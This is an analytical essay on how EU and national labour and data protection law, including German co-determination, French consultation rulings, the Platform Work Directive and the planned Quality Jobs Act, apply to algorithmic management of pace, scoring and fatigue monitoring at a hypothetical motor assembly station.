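| Stop | The plant must check that it protects people at this station and keep it working | Probably lawful if the plant deletes images at once and uses them for nothing else |
| Pace | The plant must consult workers, assess the strain and reduce it, but there is no maximum speed | Few limits if the plant removes the link to individual workers |
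| Scoring | The plant must assess stress from constant scoring and from who gets the worst tasks | Limits on data and storage, probably an impact assessment, and human review of serious decisions |
| Fatigue | An alert does not replace reducing the causes of fatigue | Hard to justify in its present form |

The fatigue camera is the hardest to justify legally. Its readings are probably health data, which an employer may use only under narrow exceptions. The exception for occupational medicine requires a professional with a duty of secrecy to be responsible for the data, but the camera alerts the shift supervisor. Another exception covers duties under employment law, so the plant could argue that it needs the camera to keep people safe. It would have to find a national law or collective agreement that allows this use and protects the workers, and explain why more breaks would not be enough.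 Sending the alert only to the worker would make the camera easier to justify.

How Article 22 applies to the scoring function depends largely on what the plant does with the scores. Being given a worse task for one afternoon is unlikely to count as a "significant" effect, but losing a bonus or being dismissed would. In those cases, the supervisor would need the authority and the time to disagree with the software.

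Data protection law does little to constrain the pace function. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with the GDPR and still impose unreasonable targets, because the law was not designed to protect working conditions. At a station with one worker, completion times are personal data as long as the plant can match them to the shift roster. But the software can set a pace without data on who was working. If the plant feeds it only averages over several weeks and many workers, the GDPR has little or no bearing on whether the speed is 60 motors an hour or 70.

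The remaining duty is the one in the 1989 Framework Directive. If the plant's survey shows that more people are rushing and the plant does nothing, workers or their representatives can take the matter to the labour inspectorate under Article 11. Depending on national law, an inspector could order a new risk assessment or specific changes to the work, but would have to use evidence from that plant to justify a slower line.

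## What information, consultation and co-determination add

Labour inspectors may not visit the motor plant for years, but the assemblers are there every shift and will be the first to notice if the line has become too fast. Their power to do something about it depends largely on the rights they have before the software starts running. A right to information requires management to tell them or their elected representatives about the pace function. A right to consultation also requires management to hear their views before it decides, although it can then ignore them. Co-determination requires management to get their agreement, or a ruling from a neutral body instead.

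The AI Act requires employers to tell workers about high-risk systems, but not to consult them. Other EU laws do require consultation, but the EU leaves co-determination to national governments.

### An EU right to be heard

The general EU law on informing and consulting employees is *Directive 2002/14/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002). Each government chooses whether to apply it to companies with at least 50 employees or to workplaces with at least 20. A company whose only plant has 40 workers therefore has duties under it in some countries but not in others.

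Employers must inform and consult worker representatives on decisions likely to lead to "substantial changes in work organisation". The representatives must get the information early enough to study it. They can then give an opinion, meet management and get a reasoned response. The two sides must consult "with a view to reaching an agreement", but they don't have to reach one.

The legislators did not define "substantial". The scoring function probably qualifies, because it changes who decides on tasks and how. The pace function is more debatable. A union could point to the lost pauses, while the employer could reply that the same people still fit the same parts at the same stations. A later update that adds two motors an hour might not count as substantial on its own, even if several such updates together would.

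An employer can make representatives keep information confidential, or withhold it if disclosure would seriously harm the company. A supplier that wants to protect its scoring formula would find it easier to justify a confidentiality requirement than a refusal to disclose the formula.

The Directive requires governments to provide court or administrative procedures and "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties, but it does not say that a decision made without consultation is void. It also takes effect only through national law. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice found that France had wrongly left some workers out of the headcount for worker representation, but that a union could not use the Directive, or the right to consultation in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, to have the French rule set aside in a dispute with a private employer.

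### The 2020 agreement on keeping humans in control

To fill some of the gaps, European trade union and employer organisations negotiated a framework agreement on digitalisation from June 2019 to March 2020 and signed it in June 2020, according to ETUC's *European Social Partners Framework Agreement on Digitalisation Interpretation Guide* (2022). The agreement covers all sectors, including manufacturing.

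The European Social Partners (2020) wrote that human control over machines and AI "should be guaranteed in the workplace", but did not specify which human their "human in control" principle refers to. At the assembly station, a production manager who sets the output target and can switch off the pace function has control, while the assembler has none. The union federation IndustriAll Europe prefers the term "human-in-command" and connects it with workers' own autonomy and skills.

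Some of the agreement's other provisions are more concrete. If an employer asks someone to train for a digital change, the employer should pay, and the training should take place in working hours where possible. Companies should collect data only for a specific purpose, and workers should be able to contest an AI system's assessment of them. A risk assessment should cover psychological safety and cognitive fatigue. But the agreement presents all of these as "measures to be considered", and it also protects employers' right to organise the work.

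Under Article 155 of the TFEU, European unions and employers can jointly ask the Council to turn an agreement into EU law, or they can leave their national members to carry it out. They chose the second route for this agreement. In its guide, the ETUC calls the agreement binding on the member organisations. A national employers' federation may therefore have a duty to its partners to try to promote the agreement, but the owner of the motor plant has no duty to its workers under it, and no court can enforce it across the EU.

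National unions and employers had three years to implement the European framework agreement on digitalisation and had to report on it every year. Battista (2024) found in *The European Framework Agreement on Digitalisation* that France, Italy, Slovenia, Slovakia and Lithuania were missing from the first two annual reports, and that Germany and Sweden contributed only to the first. The third report, *Implementation of the ETUC/BusinessEurope/SMEunited/SGI Europe Framework agreement on Digitalisation* (ETUC, BusinessEurope, SMEunited and SGI Europe, 2023), has blank entries for France, Spain, Sweden, Slovakia and Slovenia.

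Blank entries may not mean that nothing happened, but several of the completed ones are also discouraging. Portugal's main employers' confederation sent the text to its members again and reported no new activities. Greek unions and employers went further than most countries by making the agreement part of their national collective agreement in 2021. They then failed to hold the first meeting on how to carry it out. In Estonia, such an agreement binds only the members of the organisations that sign it, unless it concerns pay or working time.

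Belgium reported 340 company agreements, but they were about the right to disconnect from work after hours. Belgian law required companies with at least 20 employees to set rules on this if their sector had not done so. That legal duty probably led to more of these agreements than the European text did.

### Germany, where management needs consent

German workers can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent employees. Many small firms have no council, but large factories usually have one. The *Works Constitution Act* (2001), which Gesetze im Internet publishes in an official English text, sets out the councils' powers.

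The works council's most important power over AI is in section 87(1) no. 6, which requires an employer to get the council's consent before introducing or using technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any technology suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, reports that 80% of IT applications can be used to draw conclusions about their users' performance or behaviour.

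The AI Act classifies systems largely by the supplier's stated purpose, so the pace function probably falls outside the high-risk list. A German plant would still need the works council's consent to use it, because it records completion times at a station with one worker. The plant would need that consent even if the software were a fixed formula without AI.

The power has limits. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see how they used it. Team averages over several weeks could also fall outside the power if the plant cannot trace them to individuals or small groups.

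Section 90 also requires the employer to inform the works council of plans to use AI and to discuss the effects on employees early enough to take the council's suggestions into account. Since 2021, section 80(3) has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess an AI system, so the employer can no longer dispute the need for one. The employer pays, but the two sides still have to agree on the expert, the fee and the scope of the work.

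If they cannot agree on the system itself, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the two sides agree on a neutral chair, often a labour court judge. If they cannot agree, the labour court appoints one. The members vote first without the chair. If there is no majority, they discuss the matter again and the chair votes too. The committee's decision takes the place of an agreement. A court can overturn it if the committee has gone beyond its discretion.

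The works council can't block the software forever, but it can usually delay its use until there is an agreement or a ruling. If management starts early, the council can ask a labour court for an injunction. Austria's law is stronger on control systems that affect human dignity. According to Eurofound's *Austria* (2023), these systems are illegal without the works council's consent, and no conciliation body can override a refusal.

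### What unions and companies have agreed

German works agreements on software commonly ban the employer from using the data to monitor individual workers, or allow it only for listed purposes such as investigating a suspected crime. Applied to the scoring function, such a clause could let the plant count defects by product type but not by worker. Most works agreements are internal documents, so it is hard to tell how many cover AI on the shop floor.

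The published sector agreements are less specific. In 2021 the metal and electrical industry in North Rhine-Westphalia adopted an agreement that covers digital transformation. According to ETUC, BusinessEurope, SMEunited and SGI Europe, the employer and the works council jointly analyse what is changing and can then negotiate a "future collective agreement" for the company, but they do not have to conclude one. Such an agreement may, for example, redistribute working time or pay. A 2015 agreement in the same industry does set detailed rules on when employees are entitled to training.

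Volkswagen's 2019 plan for digital transformation set stricter terms, though it mainly covered office work. The company could cut up to 4,000 administrative jobs over four years, but it had to create at least 2,000 digital ones, raise its training budget to about €160 million and rule out forced redundancies until 2029. In September 2024, with sales under pressure, Volkswagen gave notice to end its job guarantee. After strikes, the two sides agreed on a new guarantee until the end of 2030 and more than 35,000 job cuts through voluntary departures and retirement. A binding job guarantee can therefore still be renegotiated when it becomes expensive.

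The best precedent for regulating the pace of work is an agreement that the metalworkers' union IG Metall won in part of south-west Germany in 1973, after a strike. It gave piece-rate workers at least five minutes of recovery time per hour and aimed for assembly-line work cycles of at least a minute and a half. Workers at the invented station have 60 seconds per motor, and had only about 65 before the software arrived. None of the EU laws that apply to the pace function sets a figure for hourly recovery time or cycle length.

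### A French court stops a pilot

French companies with at least 50 employees must consult their works council before introducing new technology. The council normally has a month to give an opinion, or two months if it brings in an expert. The company can still go ahead if the opinion is negative.

Companies often test software before making a final decision, so courts have had to decide when a test becomes actual deployment. In January 2024, a company presented its works council with a plan for several AI applications, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins. The works council later sued in Nanterre because the company had started using the applications without waiting for the council's opinion. The company replied that it was only experimenting and did not have to consult yet, according to the legal weekly Semaine sociale Lamy (2025).

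On 14 February 2025 the judge suspended the applications until the consultation ended. The judge treated the pilot as a first implementation because some of the applications had been in use for several months (CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*). In July 2025 a judge in Créteil suspended generative AI tools at a press group for similar reasons, and was the first to rely expressly on the introduction of new technology as a ground for consultation (CMS's *L'IA suspendue*).

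In February 2026 the Paris court took a narrower view, holding that Microsoft's Copilot 365 assistant was not an important enough project to require consultation. CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* explains that a company need not consult over a short pilot if it has not yet decided to deploy the tool. These are all interim orders, so courts may still change how they distinguish a trial from a deployment.

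A French works council could probably stop the motor plant from running the pace function as a six-month "test". The council would then have time to bring in an expert and propose a slower line. But once the consultation ended, the plant could run the line at 60 motors an hour, whereas a German plant would still need an agreement or a ruling.

### Poland, where fewer workers have representatives

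Poland has implemented the 2002 Directive, but Polish works councils are uncommon, and most private-sector workers are not in a union. Many plants therefore have no representatives who have experience questioning a software purchase.

National talks have not made up for this. Polish unions and employers reported "not much progress" on the European digitalisation agreement in 2022 and early 2023, which they blamed partly on inflation, the war in Ukraine and other changes to labour law. A bill in parliament since March 2022 would have made employers tell company unions about the parameters and rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions. All the union confederations supported it, but the employers' side was "definitely sceptical". Even if the bill had passed, some plants would have had no union to receive the information.

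Health and safety law still gives workers without a works council the right to be consulted, but an assembler who answers alone, perhaps on a temporary contract, is in a much weaker position than a works council with a lawyer and an expert.

### Does participation improve the job or only its acceptance?

Managers may consult workers because workers who are consulted are more willing to accept a system. This can be useful for everyone, but it doesn't mean the system is better for the workers.

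In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, a laboratory experiment for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Milanez (2025) tested whether consultation can also change the design of an algorithmic management system. Workers from three German manufacturing firms took part in a simulation of such a system, which the experiment altered to affect both the firm's productivity and the workers' job quality. Workers, managers and works council members then discussed how to design the system and agreed on a version that, in their judgement, kept the productivity gains and improved job quality.

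This is encouraging because it suggests that the people concerned can find a better design. Aloisi and De Stefano go further and write that consultation preserved productivity gains while improving job quality. But the finding rests on participants' opinions of a simulated design, which are weaker evidence than measurements of output and strain on a real production line a year later. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more participants and in other sectors and countries. Repeating it in another country would be particularly useful because German managers know that a works council can hold up a monitoring system, which gives them a reason to compromise that managers elsewhere may lack.

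Surveys also suggest that consultation helps workers, but they do not prove it. The OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace*, which covers manufacturing and finance in seven countries, links both consultation and training to better outcomes for workers. However, well-run companies may consult more and also treat people better in other ways. Whom companies consult matters too. In a later OECD survey, 63% of firms said they consulted workers about algorithmic management, but TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, notes in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that they mostly consulted managers. TUAC also cites evidence from the Nordic countries that harm is smaller where workers have substantial influence over company decisions.

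A much older experiment shows why acceptance and job quality need separate measures. In 1948 the psychologists Lester Coch and John French reported on changes to sewing jobs in an American pyjama factory. In the group that was only told of a change, output dropped and stayed low, and 17% of the workers quit within 40 days. Groups that helped to plan the new job were soon producing about 14% more than before. The groups were very small, and a later version in a Norwegian shoe factory found no clear effect on output. Even the American result mostly shows that participation was good for the factory, because the fact that workers stayed and produced more does not show whether they went home less tired.

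Formal rights may also change less than either side expects. In a 2022 review of research on co-determination, the economists Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer found zero or small positive effects on workers and firms. One of their explanations was that the laws give workers little real authority. Most of this research covers seats on company boards and general outcomes such as wages, so it provides little evidence about a works council's power over one piece of software.

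### Delay and cost

Employers' main objection to co-determination is that it slows them down, and Ius Laboris warns of disadvantages in international competition. The objection is strongest for harmless software, because if most IT applications could in theory reveal something about a worker's performance, a works council can demand talks over a new spreadsheet as well as over a camera that detects fatigue. BusinessEurope (2023) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on how a company uses it, which is a reasonable argument for lighter procedures in simple cases.

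French employers have a related complaint. *Déploiement de l'IA*, by the law firm CMS, calls some of the judges' reasoning legally debatable and warns companies that a court could suspend their projects. But the Nanterre case is a poor example of slow consultation, because the suspension came 13 months after the company first presented its plan, whereas a proper consultation with an expert should normally take two months.

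In Germany, 56% of companies introducing new processes had internal conflicts over the resulting reorganisation, according to *Digitale und ökologische Transformation, betriebliche Konfliktfelder und die Rolle von Betriebsräten* (Stettes, 2024). This does not show that works councils caused the conflicts, because people also argue about shifts and staffing where there is no council.

The OECD also asked firms why they do not use algorithmic management. In Germany, France, Italy and Spain, cost was the main reason and staff resistance came second. Employers can read this as proof that workers hold back technology, or as a reason to consult them early, since workers with no legal right to resist a system can still work around it or leave.

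The review by Jäger and colleagues gives employers little reason to expect serious economic damage from co-determination, but averages can hide bad outcomes at individual firms. A carmaker can easily absorb expert fees and several days before a conciliation committee, but a firm with 60 employees might well drop a useful project to avoid them. A works agreement that approves routine software in advance would reduce the burden on both firms.

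### The assembly station with and without a works council

The table compares a German plant that has a works council with one where the workers have no representatives.

| Function | With a works council | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The council can insist that the plant delete the images and use them only for safety | Management sets the rules within machine safety and data protection law |
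| Pace | The plant needs consent as long as it can trace completion times to individuals | Management sets the speed after asking workers about health risks |
| Scoring | The council can demand that scores play no part in bonuses or dismissals | Workers depend on data protection law and, for newer systems, on the AI Act from December 2027 |
| Fatigue | The council can refuse the camera, or accept it only if the alert goes to the worker alone | Workers can complain to the data protection authority |

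Suppose management wants to run the line at 60 motors an hour and the works council wants to stay at 55. Management needs the council's consent for the software, so it has a reason to bargain over the speed too. The two sides might agree on a maximum of 58, which gives the assembler about 62 seconds per motor, and on a small stock of parts so that people can work ahead again.

If the council and the employer don't agree, the council's position is weaker than the word "consent" suggests. Its power over monitoring protects workers from surveillance, so a conciliation committee using that power would be more likely to limit the data than the speed of work. The council's say in health protection, under section 87(1) no. 7, fits the problem better. But German courts let a committee impose health measures only once a hazard has been established, usually in a risk assessment. The council would therefore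 need the survey that shows more people rushing, and it can insist on a say in how the plant carries it out.

Management could also switch the pace function to averages over many workers and weeks. It would then probably no longer need consent under the monitoring rule, but it would still have to discuss the plan with the council and negotiate over any health risk. In the plant without representatives, management could ask the assemblers for their views and start the faster line a few days later.

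## The dispute over a binding EU law on algorithmic management

A German works council can bargain over the pace function, while Polish assemblers without representatives mostly depend on management's goodwill. Trade unions want an EU law that gives all workers the same minimum rights over algorithmic management. The term covers software that assigns, monitors or evaluates work, or makes other decisions about workers, with or without AI. People who work through apps such as Uber already have such a law, at least on paper. Employers' organisations say other companies don't need one.

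The European Commission plans to cover algorithmic management in its Quality Jobs Act, but it had apparently not published a proposal by 5 December 2026. For now, the best guides to what the law might contain are the rules for platforms and a detailed request from the European Parliament.

### Two consultations before a proposal

Under Article 154 of the TFEU, the Commission has to consult the social partners (unions and employers) twice before it proposes a social law, first on the possible direction of EU action and then on its content. In the second round, they can tell the Commission that they would rather negotiate an agreement themselves. They then have nine months to reach one, unless they and the Commission agree to extend the talks.

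If unions and employers reach an agreement, they can ask the Council to turn it into law, and Parliament gets no vote. The EU's rules on part-time and fixed-term work came about this way in the 1990s. But the Commission can decline to put an agreement to the Council, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2021. Employers also have little reason to negotiate unless they expect a stricter law if talks fail. The last big attempt, on telework and the right to disconnect, collapsed in 2023.

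Without an agreement, the Commission can propose a directive, which Parliament and the Council amend until both accept the same text. To pass a directive on working conditions, the Council needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 governments, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Governments then usually get about two years to write the directive into national law.

The EU's law on platform work took five years to go from proposal to implementation deadline. The Commission proposed it in December 2021. Governments failed to approve a first deal with Parliament in December 2023 and a second in February 2024. They accepted the second deal in March 2024 and had until 2 December 2026 to implement it. At that speed, a law on algorithmic management proposed in December 2026 would reach the motor plant at the end of 2031. It could go faster, because much of the dispute over platform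 work was about when a rider counts as an employee, and factory workers usually are employees. But a law covering all employers would also have many more opponents.

### Rules for delivery apps, but not for factories

Directive (EU) 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive, has a chapter on algorithmic management that covers four main subjects:

- **Data.** A platform may not use automated systems to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, to infer their state of health, or to predict whether they will join a union.
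- **Human oversight.** The platform needs enough competent staff with the authority to override the software. With workers' representatives, it must evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years. Only a human may suspend or close someone's account.
- **Human review.** Workers can ask for an explanation of a decision and then for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks.
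- **Safety.** The platform must assess the risks of its systems, including psychosocial ones, and may not use them in a way that puts "undue pressure" on platform workers.

The rule on undue pressure is the closest EU law has come to limiting how hard software may make people work. It is a prohibition, so it goes further than the 1989 Framework Directive's duty to alleviate work at a set rate. But the legislators did not define "undue", and the safety rules protect only riders who have an employment relationship.

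None of this applies to the motor plant, because it sells motors and is not a digital labour platform. Such a platform provides a service at a customer's request, at least partly online, and organising people's paid work is an essential part of that service. If the plant hired temporary assemblers through an app, the Directive might cover the software that offered them shifts, but not the software that set their pace on the line.

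Most platform workers can't yet rely on these rules either. On 1 December 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having adopted the necessary laws. About half of the other 24 member states were debating theirs. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), citing a count by the news site EUobserver, reports that Lithuania brought the number to four by the deadline. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the Directive. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes how the chamber that represents Germany's state governments had to press the federal government for a draft.

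The late governments risk fines, but in the meantime a rider in one of those countries generally can't enforce the Directive against a private platform. Even in the countries that were on time, according to the American digital rights group EFF, workers rarely have the means to take on their bosses in court and need unions to do it for them. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) has published a manual for this purpose, *Negotiating the Algorithm*.

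### What Parliament asked for in December 2025

Under Article 225 of the TFEU, the European Parliament can ask the Commission to propose a law but can't propose one itself. It made such a request on 17 December 2025 in its resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). The annex has eleven non-binding recommendations, written much like articles of a law.

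The first two would extend the platform rules to "every worker and employer in the Union" and adopt those rules' definition of algorithmic management. That definition doesn't depend on AI, so it would also cover a spreadsheet that ranks workers by fixed rules.

The third, on transparency, would require employers to tell workers in writing what a system is for, which decisions it takes or supports, what data it uses, how it affects working conditions and who oversees it. They would have to do this by a worker's first day, before any change that substantially affects working conditions, and whenever a worker asks. This is far more than the notice the AI Act requires. But Parliament limited the general description of the system to what workers need to do their jobs, understand the system's influence on decisions and use their rights. A supplier could cite that limit to keep its formula secret.

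The fourth recommendation would clarify when employers must consult workers. Under the 2002 directive on informing and consulting employees, an employer must consult only on decisions likely to lead to "substantial changes". Parliament wants this to include any new system or update that directly affects pay, evaluation, working arrangements, task allocation or working time. The consultation would have to cover work intensity and the effects on health, among other things. The plant's managers could then no longer argue that an update adding two motors an hour was too small to discuss. But the 2002 directive's workforce-size thresholds would presumably still apply, and management could still go ahead after hearing objections.

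The fifth lists banned practices, where Parliament went further than the platform rules. Employers could not process data on workers' "emotional, psychological or neurological states", cognitive activity, biometrics or health. They also could not read private messages, track people off duty, or predict who might join a union. Only the ban on reading private messages has exceptions, for legal obligations and vital interests.

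Parliament's proposed ban is too broad as it stands. Taken literally, it would stop employers from using fingerprint locks or recording sick leave, though Parliament probably meant it to cover only algorithmic systems. Even then, it might prohibit the drowsiness warnings that EU law requires in new lorries, and a fatigue alert that goes only to the worker would probably be illegal. The Commission would have to add exceptions for safety and for ordinary personnel records.

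The sixth recommendation would require a human to take all decisions on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, discipline and changes in pay. Workers could ask for an explanation when software had taken or substantially influenced a decision on essential aspects of their employment, including task allocation. They could ask for a review if they thought the decision infringed their rights. If the review found an infringement, the employer would have to put it right, compensate for any damage and, where appropriate, change the system or stop using it. Workers or their representatives could also request a review of the whole system if they had good reason to think it threatened people's well-being.

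The seventh would require employers to include algorithmic management in their risk assessments, in cooperation with workers' representatives, and to look at psychosocial risks and undue pressure. Much of this repeats the 1989 Framework Directive, but spelling it out could help inspectors as Denmark's explicit rule on time pressure does.

The last four deal with enforcement and existing rights. Labour inspectorates would check the systems' effects on health, and data protection authorities would check the use of data. Employers could not retaliate against workers who used their rights, and governments and social partners could adopt better protections.

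Parliament has answered three of the five questions for identifying a binding duty. It says who would have the duties (employers), what they would have to do and who would check. It sets no date and recommends no fines, although the Platform Work Directive allows fines as high as those under the GDPR for breaches of its rules on data, oversight and review.

Parliament also qualified its demands. It asked the Commission to assess the effects on competitiveness and small firms first, to avoid overlap with existing laws, and to keep paperwork down. In the resolution itself, it said workplace technology should be "meticulously overseen rather than restrained".

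When Parliament voted, the Commission had already been consulting on the subject for 13 days as part of the Quality Jobs Act, which has become its response to Parliament's request. The Commission has said the Act aims to make automated decisions "more transparent and human-centred" and to protect employees from excessive monitoring. This description covers Parliament's demands on transparency, oversight and surveillance in outline, but it doesn't mention the pace of work.

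### The Quality Jobs Act so far

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the Act in September 2025. On 4 December 2025 the Commission published a Quality Jobs Roadmap, a non-binding policy paper, and opened the first consultation. It had prepared the Roadmap through more than 50 discussions with around 200 organisations, according to the European Parliament's *Quality jobs roadmap*.

The first consultation, which ended in January 2026, drew replies from 12 trade union and 22 employer organisations at EU level. The Commission had planned the second for the spring but did not open it until 20 July. *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists five areas: algorithmic management, health and safety, subcontracting, fair digital and green transitions, and enforcement. This consultation closed on 28 September, after which unions and employers could have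 negotiated. They apparently didn't, since Aloisi and De Stefano reported on 30 November that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president in charge, hoped to adopt the proposal in early December.

The Act may not be a single law. In December 2025, Agence Europe described it as either one piece of legislation or a package of initiatives, some of them non-legislative. In August 2026, Angene wrote in *The EU Quality Jobs Act* that the Commission had still not confirmed whether there would be one directive or several, or whether all five areas would get new measures. In a single directive, a dispute over subcontracting could delay the rules on algorithmic management for years, while separate directives could allow governments to pass the easier ones and shelve the one on algorithmic management.

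The health and safety part could be more useful than the part on algorithms for regulating the pace of work. The Commission is revising the EU's directive on workplaces, and Angene expects the revision to deal better with psychosocial and ergonomic risks. Rules on those risks could apply to a fast production line whether or not an algorithm sets its speed.

Unions worry that the Commission will settle for guidance. In its response to the second consultation, ETUC said that the Commission had found the right problems but often listed non-legislative measures as possible solutions. Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026) reports that Susanna Salovaara, who runs the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, fears that the political climate will weaken the new rules. EU legislators have given her some grounds for this fear by using the Digital Omnibus to postpone the AI Act's employment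 rules and weaken its training duty.

### Are the existing rules enough?

The BDA, Germany's main employers' federation, argues that existing law already covers AI at work and that more rules would slow its use. BusinessEurope and the ETUC disagreed about the need for new legislation in their replies to the first consultation, according to Agence Europe's *Quality jobs*.

The employers have a good case on some uses of software. Data protection law already restricts dismissal by algorithm, and the Dutch authority's fine against Uber shows that the law can be enforced, though slowly. European companies also seem to use software less harshly than American ones. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports an OECD survey in which 4% of European firms used software to sanction workers, compared with 67% in the United States. Stan attributes the gap to the law,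 though unions, works councils and management habits may also explain part of it. A gap this large still makes it hard to argue that European workers have no protection.

The same survey weakens the employers' argument that existing laws are sufficient, because most of the tools it covered were not AI and so fall outside the AI Act. For software that sets the pace of a production line without using data on individuals, the only protections employers can still cite are the general duties in health and safety law and, in larger workplaces, a right to be consulted if the change is substantial.

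The claim that new rules would slow the use of AI is harder to test. Cost was the main reason firms gave the OECD for not using algorithmic management, and compliance may be part of that cost. The concern about overlap is also fair, since a plant with a high-risk scoring system could have to complete a data protection assessment and a health and safety assessment, meet the AI Act's oversight duties, and then carry out a fourth set of tasks under the new law. The Commission could reduce this duplication by accepting one combined assessment. Leaving the pace function out of the law would be an odd solution, because the fewest existing rules apply to that function.

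I think the employers' best argument is about definitions.

Parliament acknowledged that algorithmic management is often part of older software rather than a separate product, and that estimates of the share of companies using it range from a quarter to 80%. That range is too wide to establish how many employers the law would cover or what it would cost them. The platform definition narrows the scope a little, because it limits decision-making systems to those that support decisions with significant effects on workers, but a shift roster with a few formulas could still qualify.

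The unions want a dedicated directive on AI and algorithmic systems at work. According to industriAll Europe, the ETUC's demands include a right to challenge and overturn automated decisions, access to data for workers' representatives, mandatory union involvement and a ban on intrusive practices. Most of these demands resemble Parliament's list. *Regulating AI at Work* (Adams-Prassl, 2026) also finds gaps in existing law. Its proposal would limit the legal grounds on which employers may process data for algorithmic management and include an explicit test of whether the processing is proportionate.

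Aloisi and De Stefano go beyond Parliament's requests: they would require employers to suspend harmful systems, whether or not they are AI, and would hold software suppliers accountable for flawed ones. Supplier accountability would close a gap in machine safety law, which doesn't cover the separate supplier of the pace function. But a directive based on Article 153 mainly regulates employers, so duties for suppliers might fit better in product law.

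They also argue that consultation shortly before installation gives workers no real influence, and that collective bargaining should cover a system's introduction and design. They are probably right about late consultation, but the EU has limited power to change it. An EU right of co-determination would need the agreement of every government, including those of countries where works councils barely exist. A directive could more easily require governments to promote bargaining. The 2022 directive on minimum wages does this for countries where collective agreements cover fewer than 80% of workers, and the Court of Justice upheld that part in November 2025. Promoting bargaining would not help a plant that has no union, at least for some years.

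The European Parliament's research service found that most algorithmic management assists human managers rather than replacing them, but that it often increases work intensity despite their oversight (EPRS, 2025). Neither side has a good answer to this finding. It weakens the employers' case because it suggests that having a manager in charge doesn't protect workers from a faster pace. It also weakens the case for making "human in control" the centre of a new law, because the human who controls the pace may be a production manager who is satisfied with a fast pace, such as 60 motors an hour.

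In March 2026, the European Economic and Social Committee adopted an opinion setting out a roadmap for AI that strengthens workers' rights and improves job quality in a fair and competitive digital transition (EESC, 2026). These broad aims don't settle the dispute over legislation. When the Committee called for new rules in an earlier opinion on "pro-worker" AI, its employers' group tabled a counter-opinion.

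### What would change for the assembler

If the EU adopted Parliament's recommendations with sensible exceptions for safety, the scoring function would change the most. The assembler could ask why the software keeps assigning the worst task, without waiting for a dismissal or proving a serious effect. A plant that reassigns 150 people twice a shift makes 300 such decisions, but it would have to explain only those that someone asked about. A manager would have to decide on any bonus cut. The new duties would also apply to systems already in use, so workers would be informed even about older systems that the AI Act exempts.

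The fatigue camera would have to be removed, or at least stop sending alerts to the supervisor. The stop function would stay much the same, apart from a few lines in the written information for workers.

For the pace function, the plant would have to explain the software, consult representatives about work intensity and assess whether the speed puts undue pressure on workers. It could no longer avoid most of these duties by using averages instead of individual completion times, because the definition of a decision-making system doesn't depend on personal data. This would be an improvement for an assembler whose plant has representatives but no German-style works council. The plant could still choose 60 motors an hour if it assessed the strain as acceptable, and anyone who objected would have to show that the assessment was wrong.

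The law would also allow the plant to replace the assembler with a second robot arm. Parliament's rule that a human must decide on dismissals would not prevent this, because a manager would approve both the purchase and the dismissal. The EU's directive on collective redundancies requires consultation only when dismissals reach a threshold. In a plant with 200 workers, that is 20 dismissals within 30 or 90 days, depending on the country, so replacing four assemblers would not reach it. Even when the threshold is met, employers must consult the workers and notify the authorities, but they don't need the workers' consent.

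National governments can go further, within limits. In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that a country may in principle let an authority block mass redundancies, but that Greece's criteria were too vague and restricted companies' freedom too much. The ETUC is asking for less on this point in the Quality Jobs Act. It wants a right to training during working time and rules on how companies anticipate and manage change, which could help the assembler find another job but would not save the current one.

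This creates a slightly awkward incentive to automate. A plant that keeps the assembler would have to explain the scores, assess the strain and consult on the pace, while a plant that installs the robot arm would have none of these duties at that station. But the duties would cost little compared with a robot arm, so they would rarely determine whether a plant automates.
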